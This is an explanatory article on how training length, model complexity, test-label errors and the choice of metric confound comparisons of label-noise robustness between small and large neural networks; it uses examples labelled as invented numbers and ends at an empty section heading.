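# Confounds in comparing label-noise robustness across model sizes

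## Noisy labels, memorization and how robustness is measured

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a machine-learning model's training data. Most research on it concerns supervised classification, in which each training example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label for its class. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters (its numerical weights) until its outputs match the labels. Large datasets nearly always contain wrong labels, because annotators make errors or lack expertise, and automatic pipelines take class names from the text around an image on the web. A network is robust to label noise to the extent that it classifies new inputs correctly despite wrong labels in its training data.

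Researchers disagree about whether larger networks are more or less robust to label noise. Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, recorded two opposed views. One is that deep networks, not large ones in particular, withstand random label noise without any special algorithm. The other is that large networks easily fit every wrong label, and that smaller ones may be more robust because their limited capacity acts as regularization, a restraint on overfitting. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found in arithmetic experiments that, among networks big enough to fit all their training labels, the bigger ones generalized better. By contrast, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, suggested that lower-capacity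 models may be more useful where wrong labels are common. These last two studies differ greatly in design. Liu and Lu added random errors to training labels and widened a single architecture, while Northcutt and colleagues compared published classifiers on naturally occurring errors in test labels.

### Kinds of label noise

The noise rate is the share of training labels that are wrong, but it doesn't specify which wrong labels occur. Under symmetric noise, each wrong label comes uniformly from the incorrect classes, so with C classes and a noise rate p, an example has probability p/(C − 1) of carrying any particular wrong label. Class-dependent noise uses a table that gives the probability of each possible label for each true class. It reflects which classes are confused with each other, so a deer is labeled a horse more often than a truck. Instance-dependent noise also varies with the individual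 input, so a blurred photograph is mislabeled more often than a sharp one of the same animal. In the formulation of Gu and colleagues, it also depends on the rater's expertise.

Most experiments use symmetric noise because it is easy to generate and control, but it imitates human error poorly. Gu and colleagues compared three kinds of simulated noise with human labels on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, using about 50 human labels for each of its 10,000 test images. They measured distance on a scale where 0 means identical label distributions and 1 means no overlap. At a 13% error rate, the distance from the human labels was 0.207 for symmetric noise, 0.196 for class-dependent noise, and 0.180 for an instance-dependent simulation built from the mistakes of trained classifiers. At 52%, all three distances were between 0.74 and 0.79. The order is as expected,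 but the margins are small. The human raters erred less than 5% of the time, so the researchers had to multiply the human errors artificially to reach these rates.

Web data contains labeling errors that shuffling a dataset's labels cannot produce. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) collected mislabeled images through image search, had three to five annotators check each one, and mixed them into two training sets at controlled rates of up to 80%. These images looked more like genuine members of their labeled class than randomly relabeled images do, and they could show things that belonged to none of the dataset's classes.

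The same nominal noise rate can mean different shares of wrong labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, corrupted a label by drawing a new one from all the classes, including the true one, so some "corrupted" labels were still correct. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) gives the expected share of wrong labels under this scheme as ρ(N − 1)/N, where ρ is the share of examples selected for relabeling and N is the number of classes. With ten classes, a nominal rate of 80% makes 72% of the labels wrong and leaves 28% correct. Jiang and colleagues excluded the true class, so the same nominal rate leaves only 20% correct. They warn that tiny changes in the noise distribution can lead to contradictory findings, and point to the robustness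 under massive noise that Rolnick and colleagues reported in 2017.

### How networks fit wrong labels

In each update step of training, the algorithm takes a batch of examples, computes how the loss (a penalty for mismatch between outputs and labels) changes with every parameter, and shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. An epoch is one pass over the whole training set. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in batches of 128, which makes 391 update steps per epoch. Liu and Lu put the entire training set into each batch, so each epoch was a single step, and ran 200,000 steps. Umar and colleagues' procedure would take about 510 epochs to make that many updates.

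A network memorizes an example when it fits that example's wrong label, which no general rule would predict. A network interpolates when it reaches about zero training error, including on examples with wrong labels. Baygorrea and Gomes set the threshold at 99.9% accuracy on the noisy training labels.

Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that standard networks can easily fit random labels. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and kept the training settings they had used for the true labels. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network (one that applies the same filters across the whole image) with 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% training accuracy. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, with over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception fitted 95.2% of random labels. Training on random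 labels took longer than on true labels by only a small constant factor. When the researchers corrupted just part of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the corruption rate. Training settings had a limited effect, though AlexNet, an older convolutional network, failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports the same outcome for the more modern ResNet-18 under symmetric noise, with training accuracy near 100% at every noise rate and lower test accuracy at higher rates.

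Networks that end up fitting every label usually pick up general patterns before they fit the wrong labels, a tendency called early learning. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different random starts. On real data, the network consistently classified the same examples correctly or incorrectly, which suggests that some of them follow shared patterns that a network learns almost at once. On random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The network at first predicted the true class for many mislabeled images and later switched to the wrong label. *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify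 Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) reports a replication at 20% symmetric noise, in which the network had memorized almost all the wrong labels by epoch 50.

Networks learn correctly labeled examples first because these dominate the gradient early in training. Liu and colleagues proved this for a linear classifier. At the start, all examples contribute to the update with similar weight, and since most labels are right, the sum points towards the true boundary between the classes. As the classifier gets the correctly labeled examples right, their contributions shrink. The contributions of mislabeled examples grow because the predictions now contradict their labels, and with enough dimensions the classifier can fit all of them. *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks* (2023) describes a similar effect in deep networks, where correctly labeled examples at first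 cancel the contribution of mislabeled ones. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) gives a proof for a two-layer convolutional network with two classes. At the end of the first stage of training, the network assigns every training example, including the mislabeled ones, to its true class. By the time the training loss has converged, the network has fitted some of the wrong labels, and its test error is at least half the smaller of the two classes' label-flipping probabilities. If each class has 20% of its labels flipped, the test error is at least 10%.

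Early stopping relies on this order by ending training after the network has learned the general patterns but before it starts memorizing. The order does not always hold, however. Liu and Lu found that their networks, both small and large, fitted wrong labels faster than correct ones in the first epochs, as did a three-layer network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They used full-batch training, and suggest that mislabeled examples can then contribute a larger gradient signal per example than correctly labeled ones. The reversal may be specific to full-batch training, but anyone who relies on early stopping should check the order first.

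### How researchers build a series of sizes

Model size usually means parameter count, the number of trainable weights. The cleanest way to vary it is to widen one architecture. Umar and colleagues used a convolutional network whose four stages have k, 2k, 4k and 8k channels, and changed only k. Doubling k roughly quadruples the parameters. Liu and Lu varied the width of a single hidden layer from 17 to 4,097 neurons. Testing many closely spaced widths also helps because test error under label noise can rise and then fall again as width increases, a pattern known as double descent that a comparison of two sizes would miss.

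Adding layers need not have the same effect. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), a model with 4 layers of width 256 memorized every mislabeled example of a reasoning task, and one with 8 layers of width 128 did not. This difference may reflect the number of weights rather than an advantage of width over depth. In a standard transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the number of weights in the layers grows with depth times the square of width, so the wider model would have about twice as many.

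The third option is to compare different published models, which takes few resources and covers the systems that people use. Parameter count is a much less meaningful measure of size across such models. In the CIFAR-10 results of Zhang and colleagues, a fully connected network with three hidden layers had 1.74 million parameters and the small Inception had 1.65 million. When trained on the original labels without regularization, the fully connected network reached 52% test accuracy and the small Inception reached 86%. Comparing these two networks would reveal almost nothing about the effect of size, even though the fully connected network has more parameters.

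### Four measures of robustness

The most common measure of robustness is test accuracy after training on noisy labels. Researchers also measure how far test accuracy drops from a clean control, which is the same model trained with the same recipe on correct labels. They can also divide the error rate after noisy training by the clean control's error rate, or count the share of wrong labels that the model has fitted.

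These measures can rank the same two models differently. In the following example, a small model reaches 85% test accuracy with clean labels and 78% with noisy ones, and a large model reaches 95% and 86%. These figures and the shares of wrong labels fitted are invented.

| Measure (invented numbers) | Small model | Large model | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after noisy training | 78% | 86% | Large |
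| Drop from the clean control | 7 points | 9 points | Small |
| Ratio of error rates | 22/15 ≈ 1.5 | 14/5 = 2.8 | Small |
| Share of wrong labels fitted | 60% | 95% | Small |

The large model is the better one to deploy because it is right more often, but the noise damaged it more. The same loss of accuracy also raises the ratio more for a model that started with fewer errors. If both models had lost 7 points, the small one would still score 1.5, while the large one would score 12/5 = 2.4. Two papers can therefore report opposite effects of size from identical results. A reader who has both accuracies can recompute the first three measures.

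A real example of this conflict appears in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), who trained each network until it fitted nearly all its labels. On CIFAR-10, raising the nominal corruption rate from 20% to 80% reduced test accuracy from 84.4% to 27.3% for a ResNet-18 and from 51.8% to 32.5% for a four-layer fully connected network. The ResNet was far more accurate at the lower rate, but it lost 57 points while the other network lost 19, and it was less accurate at the higher rate. Because the networks differ in architecture, these results don't isolate the effect of size, but they show that the choice of noise rate can reverse a ranking even when the measure stays the same.

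A network can match a wrong label by accident, which inflates the measured share of wrong labels it has fitted. Before training, a ten-class network that spreads its predictions evenly already matches about 10% of the wrong labels. Baygorrea and Gomes estimate this chance level from how often the network gives the same wrong answer to other examples of the same true class. They then rescale the measured share M to (M − chance)/(1 − chance), so that a measured 55% with a chance level of 10% becomes 50%. A low share may mean that the network resists wrong labels or that it has hardly learned anything yet, and only its accuracy on correctly labeled examples distinguishes the two.

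All four measures use the network's outputs. Li and colleagues argue for evaluating the hidden layers instead, by training a simple linear classifier on the network's internal representations with a small set of clean labels and testing how well it does. This method can make large networks look much more robust. Umar and colleagues found that in very wide networks the hidden layers carried almost the same information after moderately noisy training as after clean training, while the layer just before the output still showed the effects of the noise. Liu and Lu took a network trained on 80% wrong labels and recovered near-perfect test accuracy by keeping only the dominant frequency in each neuron's weights. The weights contained the rule even though the network's own answers, which are what a user gets, were often wrong.

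### Wrong labels in the test set

So far the test labels have been correct. If they contain errors as well, the measured error differs from the true one. Let e be the model's error rate on correct test labels, C the number of classes, and p the rate of symmetric noise in the test set. When the model is right, which happens with probability 1 − e, the test counts an error with probability p. When the model is wrong, the test counts an error unless the noisy label happens to equal the model's wrong answer, which has probability p/(C − 1). Adding the two cases gives

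measured error = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p/(C − 1)) = p + e(1 − pC/(C − 1)).

The formula holds only if the model's errors are independent of the test noise. If they are, and the noise is symmetric with p below (C − 1)/C, a model with fewer true errors also has fewer measured errors, so the ranking by accuracy doesn't change. But the gaps between the models' error rates shrink, and the ratios shrink more. With ten classes and 10% test noise, the invented models' error ratios of 1.5 and 2.8 become about 1.3 and 1.6.

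Real test noise violates the condition, because human mistakes follow patterns that a classifier can learn. Northcutt and colleagues searched for such mistakes in the test sets of ten widely used datasets. An algorithm flagged suspicious cases by comparing the given labels with a trained classifier's predictions. Five crowd workers judged each case that went to review, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three endorsed it. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, and about 6% in the ImageNet validation set, which commonly serves as a test set. For 1,428 ImageNet images, most workers agreed on a different label.

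They then scored 34 published ImageNet models. Correcting the whole test set left the ranking largely unchanged, but on the 1,428 originally mislabeled images alone, the ranking nearly reversed. On those images, NASNet-large fell from first by the original labels to 29th by the corrected ones, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. NASNet-large had reproduced the wrong label for 19.6% of these images and ResNet-18 for 6.5%. If the noise were symmetric across the 1,000 classes and independent of the models' errors, neither figure would be expected to exceed about 0.1%. Both models had learned the annotators' labeling habits, NASNet-large more thoroughly than ResNet-18. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of originally mislabeled images in the test set rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

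There are several reasons not to treat this as a general rule about model size. A ResNet-50 flagged the ImageNet images and proposed the corrections, so the set contains only errors that network could detect. In a later expert review, 16% of the unflagged images also had label problems. The pattern disappears when a model is scored as correct for having the right class among its top five answers. Two versions of SqueezeNet, a network designed to be compact, ranked 32nd and 33rd on corrected labels, so the smallest models did not do best. A similar result on CIFAR-10, where VGG-11 beat the deeper VGG-19, rests on 18 images, of which VGG-11 got 12 right and VGG-19 got 7. Northcutt and colleagues do not establish the cause. The large models may have learned errors from the training set, their designers may have tuned them to a flawed validation set, or they may be more sensitive to the shift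 in labels that correction causes.

### Confounds and causal routes

When comparing models of different sizes, a confound is a factor that differs between the models and affects the result but does not follow from size itself. Suppose an experimenter trains a small model for 200 epochs and a large one for 50 to save computing time. The number of epochs affects how many wrong labels a network memorizes, and model size did not determine either number. If the large model turns out to be more robust, its shorter training may be the whole reason.

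Faster fitting differs from a confound because it is an effect of size, and so one of the ways size can affect robustness. Arpit and colleagues found in 2017 that adding hidden units reduces the number of training iterations a network needs to fit its data, up to some limit, and Liu and Lu also saw larger networks memorize sooner. Training both models for 50 epochs removes the confound of unequal training length, but the large model may have memorized most of its wrong labels while the small one has barely begun. That difference is a real effect of size at 50 epochs, though it may vanish at 500, when both models have fitted everything.

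Whether to remove the difference in memorization as well depends on the question. A team that can train for only 50 epochs and wants to know which model will perform better for it should leave the difference in place, because treating it as a confound would remove part of the effect the team needs to know about. A researcher who wants to know whether large networks generalize worse at the same degree of memorization should compare the models when each has fitted the same share of wrong labels. Larger size may also help in other ways. Arpit and colleagues found that noisy versions of MNIST required higher-capacity networks, and conjectured that spare capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the real data. With random labels on CIFAR-10, they saw no relation between capacity and validation performance.

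Published models make confounds hard to avoid, because each comes with its own training history. ResNet-50 appears twice among the 34 models that Northcutt and colleagues scored, once from the PyTorch software library and once from Keras. On the corrected labels, the PyTorch version got 73.7% right and came second, while the Keras version got 66.8% and came 28th. Since the architecture is the same, the 7-point difference must come from training, image preparation or some other detail of the two releases. PyTorch's much deeper ResNet-152 scored 3 points lower than its ResNet-50.

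## Effective model complexity

Parameter count alone does not show whether a network can fit its wrong labels. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) trained two families of networks for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. The interpolation threshold, the smallest width that reaches zero training error, was a base width of 15 channels for simple convolutional networks and 18 for ResNet-18s. Because a ResNet-18 has many more layers, these widths correspond to roughly 90,000 and 900,000 parameters. At 300,000 parameters, a simple convolutional network would therefore fit every wrong label, while a ResNet-18 would leave some unfitted. The two families were also trained with different optimizers, and only the ResNets used data augmentation (random shifts and flips of the images).

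### What a training procedure can fit

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, proposed measuring the whole training procedure instead of the network. A training procedure T takes a set of labeled samples and returns a trained classifier. It covers the architecture and its size, the optimizer, the regularization and the length of training. Its effective model complexity (EMC) is the largest number of samples that it can fit to about zero training error:

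EMC(T) = max{n : expected training error on n samples ≤ ε}.

The expectation is over random training sets of n samples, and ε is a small tolerance. As an invented example, suppose a procedure ends with 2% training error on 10,000 samples, 9% on 20,000 and 17% on 30,000. With ε = 0.1, its EMC lies between 20,000 and 30,000.

More parameters raise effective model complexity (EMC), and so does longer training, because networks usually fit the wrong labels late. Label noise lowers EMC, since the network has to memorize each wrong label separately. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) found that networks fit significantly fewer samples with random labels than with the original ones. Data augmentation also lowers EMC, because the network must give the same label to many altered copies of each image. Regularization often lowers it too.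 In the same paper, weight decay reduced the number of samples that networks could fit.

Older measures of complexity, such as VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, describe how well a family of models can fit arbitrary labels. They do not depend on the actual labels or the training procedure. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that these measures therefore stay the same when an experimenter adds label noise or trains for longer, even though both changes affect which models have the highest test error.

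### The double descent hypothesis

Under Nakkiran and colleagues' generalized double descent hypothesis, the effect of raising effective model complexity (EMC) depends on how EMC compares with n, the number of training samples. When EMC is sufficiently smaller or sufficiently larger than n, any change to the training procedure that raises EMC lowers test error. When EMC is close to n, in the critical regime, raising it may lower or raise test error. Test error can therefore fall, rise to a peak and fall again as EMC grows, whether through more parameters or more epochs.

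The proposed explanation is that a training procedure in the critical regime can only just fit its data. Effectively one setting of the network's weights fits all the labels, and fitting the wrong ones ruins what the network has learned about the rest. A much larger network has many settings that fit everything, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels and still classifies new inputs well. Nakkiran and colleagues regard this as an intuition, proved only for linear models. In support, they found that a majority vote among five separately trained networks helped most near the critical regime, where single networks are most sensitive to the particular noise in their training data.

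It is less clear how large networks fit noisy labels. Gamba and colleagues found that their largest networks confidently predicted the wrong label for a wide range of altered versions of a mislabeled image, contrary to the common view that large networks fit each wrong label only in a tiny region around the example. These networks did better overall because they were equally consistent around the correctly labeled images, which were the majority. To test this explanation, the researchers corrupted 80% of the labels in each of 20 randomly chosen classes of CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. Double descent appeared in the test error on the untouched classes but not on the corrupted ones. A second descent under symmetric noise therefore does not guarantee that larger networks will recover on classes where the errors are concentrated.

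### Double descent by size, epochs and samples

For their main experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet-18s of many widths on CIFAR-10, up to the standard base width of 64. They used symmetric noise, data augmentation and the optimizer Adam, with one learning rate for all widths. Each network trained for 4,000 epochs, or about 1.6 million update steps. With 15% wrong labels, test error first fell with width, then rose to a peak around the interpolation threshold, and then fell again. With clean labels, the curve had only a plateau there, which grew into a peak as the researchers added noise. On CIFAR-100, a peak appeared even without added noise. Nakkiran and colleagues concluded that label noise is one way to make a task harder for the model to represent, and that this difficulty produces the peak.

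They also mapped test error over width and training epochs. The map shows double descent by model size at a fixed epoch and over training time at a fixed width, though the second effect depends on the size of the network. With 20% wrong labels, a large ResNet's test error fell, rose as the network came close to fitting all its labels, and fell again. A medium-sized ResNet could barely fit the labels by the end, and its test error fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. Networks too small to fit the labels kept improving throughout. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports a similar dependence on noise, with no double descent over epochs at 0% and a dip in test accuracy that becomes more pronounced as noise increases to 10% and 20%.

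More training samples usually lower test error, but they also raise the EMC needed to fit the data, which moves the peak towards larger models. Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers of different sizes to translate German into English on either 4,000 or 18,000 samples, without adding wrong labels. At some intermediate sizes, the models trained on 18,000 samples had higher test loss. When the researchers stopped each translation model at its best point, more data always helped. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the two effects roughly canceled for a range of widths, and four times as many samples brought no improvement.

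### A ranking that flips

This invented example shows what EMC implies for comparisons between model sizes. Two networks of the same architecture train on n = 50,000 samples, 20% of them mislabeled. Each row compares the networks after the same number of epochs.

| Training length (invented numbers) | Small model: EMC | Small model: test error | Large model: EMC | Large model: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
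| 100 epochs | 20,000 | 24% | 50,000 | 29% |
| 4,000 epochs | 50,000 | 31% | 400,000 | 17% |

After 100 epochs, the large model can just about fit its 50,000 samples, so it is at the peak in test error. The small model is still far from fitting them and has lower test error. After 4,000 epochs, the small model has reached the peak and the large one is well past it. Even in a fair comparison with matched epochs, a team would therefore report that larger models are less robust to label noise if it trained for 100 epochs, but more robust if it trained for 4,000.

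EMC does not guarantee this reversal. It shows where a model sits relative to the peak in test error, but not how high the peak is. A network too small for the task can have a higher test error than a large network at its peak, in which case the large network has the lower error at both training lengths.

### Does matching EMC isolate the effect of size?

Training each model until both have the same EMC removes most of the disagreement in the example. The small model after 4,000 epochs and the large model after 100 both have an EMC of 50,000, and their test errors are 31% and 29%. Attributing the remaining 2 points to size requires several assumptions, none of which is secure.

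Matching models by EMC requires a well-defined number, but EMC depends on the tolerance ε. Nakkiran and colleagues set ε to 0.1 by hand and say they have no principled way to choose it. This is a loose tolerance for studying label noise. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a network that has learned the true classes perfectly and memorized nothing has a training error of exactly 10%, so it counts as having fitted its data. At 20% noise, a network can meet the tolerance with half of the wrong labels unfitted. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues required a perfect fit and found that relaxing the requirement to 98% made no significant difference to their results. A tolerance well below the noise rate would at least ensure that EMC reflects memorization.

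EMC is also laborious to measure. Each value takes a series of training runs on sets of increasing size, and the available dataset may be too small to reach the EMC. CIFAR-10, for example, has only 50,000 training images, too few to verify the large model's EMC of 400,000. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues generated 20 million synthetic images partly because the standard datasets were too small. Most published experiments report only the training error at the actual n, which shows whether EMC is above or below n but not by how much.

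It is also unclear how close two EMCs must be to count as matched. Nakkiran and colleagues write that the width of the critical regime depends on the data and the training procedure in ways they do not fully understand. With n = 50,000, EMCs of 45,000 and 55,000 could both lie within the regime or on opposite sides of it. Without a defined boundary, the hypothesis is also hard to refute, because one can attribute almost any rise in test error to the critical regime after the fact. The position of the peak is uncertain too. Gamba and colleagues found that with data augmentation the peak came at a smaller width than the interpolation threshold, and suspected that their steps in width were too coarse. The training-error tolerance may explain some of the gap, since networks reach 10% training error at a smaller width than 0%.

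With label noise, test loss can rise again at the largest widths, a pattern called the final ascent. The hypothesis's prediction that higher EMC always helps beyond the critical regime is therefore too strong in this setting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also cautions that double descent does not mean larger models always generalize better.

A more basic difficulty is that EMC depends on the noise. Two models matched at 20% noise may not match at 40%, or on clean labels. Their clean controls may then sit at different distances from the peak, which again confounds the drop from the clean control. Resisting wrong labels also lowers a model's EMC on noisy data. Training a resistant model for longer, until its EMC equals that of a less resistant one, therefore removes part of the robustness being compared. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' results suggest that this part matters. They calculated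 how many more samples a network could fit with correct labels than with random ones, and found that a larger difference went with a smaller gap between training and test performance. The correlation was −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for fully connected ones.

Models with equal EMC can still differ in test error, because they can reach that EMC in different ways. In the example, the small model needed 40 times as many epochs as the large one. Other pairs might differ in depth, weight decay or augmentation, each of which can affect test error differently. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favors solutions whose loss changes little when the weights shift, improved generalization without reducing the number of samples the network could fit, even with random labels. Stephenson and Lee have also challenged EMC as an explanation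 of double descent over epochs.

Matching EMC is still useful because it rules out the most basic error, comparing a model at its peak with one that is not. The matched training procedures can fit the same number of samples, but they still differ in more than model size.

### Other measures of complexity

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues used the definition of EMC but also checked that each run had reached a minimum of the training loss, so that stopping too soon could not make a network appear inflexible. Their measure therefore describes what a network can fit once it has converged. For random labels, this capacity grew roughly in proportion to parameter count within an architecture, which supports using parameter count as a rough guide when only the width changes and every model trains to convergence. The guide fails across designs, because convolutional networks fitted more samples per parameter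 than fully connected networks or vision transformers, even with random labels, and adding layers used parameters more efficiently than widening them. Because this capacity is measured at convergence, it cannot reveal the confound in the example above, where the models differ in how close they get to convergence in 100 epochs.

Capacity can also be expressed in bits. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-style language models store about 3.64 bits per parameter. In its experiments on random bit strings, double descent began when the information in the dataset exceeded this capacity. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 bits per parameter in small transformers, and describes the underlying measurements as storage achieved in its tests, not an upper limit. A random label from ten classes contains about 3.3 bits, so the first figure amounts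 to roughly one label per parameter and the second to roughly one label per four parameters. Because the two estimates differ this much, a bits-per-parameter figure from one setup may not apply to another.

A different approach measures what a trained model does with its labels instead of how many it could fit. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, studied methods whose prediction for an input x is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights s₁(x), …, sₙ(x). They define the effective number of parameters on a set of m inputs as

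p = (n/m) × the sum, over those inputs, of s₁(x)² + … + sₙ(x)².

A method that averages the labels of the k nearest training examples gives each a weight of 1/k. The squared weights add up to 1/k, so with n training examples the effective number of parameters is p = n/k. With 10,000 training examples, copying the single nearest label has 10,000 effective parameters, and averaging ten labels has 1,000. If the labels have independent random errors with variance σ² and the weights are fixed, the average variance of the predictions is σ²p/n, which is σ²/10 when averaging ten labels.

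Curth and colleagues calculated p separately for training and test inputs. This matters because a model that interpolates reproduces each training label exactly but can still average over many labels when predicting on a new input. They then reexamined well-known cases of double descent outside deep learning. In one, experimenters had enlarged a single decision tree until it could grow no further, then added more trees and averaged their predictions. The second descent began exactly where the experimenters switched from enlarging the tree to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could shift the peak by switching earlier. When they plotted test error against p on the test inputs, the double descent curves became the classical U shape. They did not study deep networks.

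Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, extended the measure to neural networks. They approximated each update step as a linear change in the network's predictions and added up the steps, which again expresses each prediction through a weighted sum of training labels. They then trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. As width increased, the number of effective parameters kept rising on the training images but began to fall on the test images after the interpolation threshold. Beyond the threshold, larger networks therefore used less complex functions on new images. In this form, the method needs squared loss and small learning rates. It also requires gradients for every training and test example at every step, which is probably too much computation for very large networks.

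On test inputs, these effective parameters approximate how much of the label noise reaches the predictions, which is a large part of what robustness means. Matching models of different sizes on them would therefore remove much of the effect under study, and the same is true of matching on EMC. Effective parameters are more useful for explaining a difference between sizes after a comparison has found one.

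Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, favors effective dimensionality, which counts the directions in which a small change to the trained weights would sharply increase the loss. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, this count rose with width up to interpolation, then fell along with the test error. Wilson shows a similar pattern in a linear model, but Curth and colleagues argue that in linear regression this kind of measure does not fall once parameters outnumber samples. The count also depends on the cutoff chosen for "sharp", a problem similar to the one with ε.

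### When the peak matters in practice

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) question whether double descent matters outside research on it, calling it an edge case. They argue that one should not expect it under appropriate regularization, including early stopping, and note that it is generally absent from studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with scale. The original findings mostly agree. OpenAI, where Nakkiran did part of the work, summarized Nakkiran and colleagues' results by describing the peak as occurring in models trained without early stopping or regularization, and as small and easy to miss without added label noise. But early stopping does not always prevent double descent, since ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with clean labels showed it as model size increased even when the researchers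 stopped each one at its best epoch.

The peak also depends on whether predictions come from a single network or an average over many. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained convolutional networks of 13 widths on CIFAR-10, replacing 20% of the labels with random ones (which makes about 18% wrong). Single networks trained in the ordinary way showed the usual peak in test loss. They also used a noisy form of training to sample many plausible settings of the weights, and averaged the predicted probabilities. These averages showed no pronounced peak at the same widths. With entirely random labels, the best possible strategy is to give every class the same probability, which gives a test loss of 2.30. At width 14, the average matched that loss, while single networks had a loss of 8.66. Averaging 32 or more ordinarily trained networks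 also removed the peak in test error at 20% noise. Cheng and Spiegel did not test the largest modern architectures, and their sampling method only approximates the ideal average that their theory describes. Still, the results show that a comparison of single networks can make a middle-sized model look fragile when an ensemble of networks of that size would not be.

Research on label noise often creates the conditions for double descent, which may be rare in deployed systems. Experimenters add wrong labels deliberately, and many train single networks until they fit nearly all the training data, as Li and colleagues did. The most informative number to report with each test result is then the training error on the noisy labels. If the small model ends at 8% and the large one at 0%, the small one may be near its double-descent peak, and testing a few more widths or training longer would show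 whether the ranking holds.

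## Number of training epochs

Final training error depends on how long a run lasts, so researchers often train every model size for the same number of epochs. In such an epoch-matched comparison, every network trains on each label the same number of times. The networks can still be at different stages of training, because larger networks usually fit their labels in fewer epochs.

### Equal epochs, different stages

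Baygorrea and Gomes timed these stages in fully connected networks. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6. At epoch 5, the network predicted the true class for 96% of the relabeled examples at a nominal noise rate of 20%, and for 83% at a rate of 80%. By then it had memorized at most 3% of the wrong labels. Memorization began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete by epochs 18 to 23. After 200 epochs, the network had memorized 96% to 98% of the wrong labels. A comparison at epoch 5 would therefore mostly reflect how fast a network learns general patterns, while one at epoch 200 would mostly reflect how much memorization harms it.

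In the following invented example, a large network goes through the stages three times as fast as a small one. The two don't differ in any other way, so they have the same test accuracy whenever they have fitted the same share of wrong labels.

| Epochs (invented numbers) | Small: wrong labels fitted | Small: test accuracy | Large: wrong labels fitted | Large: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
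| 10 | 2% | 74% | 5% | 84% |
| 30 | 5% | 84% | 55% | 76% |
| 90 | 55% | 76% | 98% | 70% |
| 270 | 98% | 70% | 98% | 70% |

After 10 epochs, the large network leads by 10 points because the small one has not finished learning the general patterns. After 30 epochs, the large network trails by 8 points because it has fitted more than half of its wrong labels. After 270 epochs, both have fitted nearly all their training labels and perform equally well. Three teams could therefore train both networks for equal epochs and reach different conclusions about size, depending on when they stopped. A fit-matched comparison would show no difference at any stage.

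Part of the large network's speed comes from the arithmetic of a single update. With the loss ½(y − f)², one step on one example changes the network's output f by about

η(y − f) × the sum, over all weights w, of (∂f/∂w)²,

where y is the label and η is the learning rate. Widening the network adds terms to the sum. With standard initialization and the same learning rate, the output of a wider network therefore usually moves further per step. Some methods of widening networks rescale the initial weights and learning rates to cancel this effect, so the size of the speed advantage depends partly on the recipe. Liu and Lu found the advantage with all three of the optimizers they compared.

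An epoch limit can also make a slow network look like one that lacks capacity. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained convolutional networks of eight widths on randomly labeled subsets of CIFAR-10, with rescaled learning rates and a limit of 100 epochs. The width needed to fit every label within the limit grew with the size of the subset. A network that failed to do so may have been too small, or it may have needed more time. For one fairly wide network, their fitted curves imply that reaching 95% training accuracy on all of CIFAR-10 takes about 12 epochs with true labels and 36 with random ones. A 20-epoch run would end between those two points, where a modest difference in training speed greatly changes how much noise a network has fitted.

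### Which labels a network fits first

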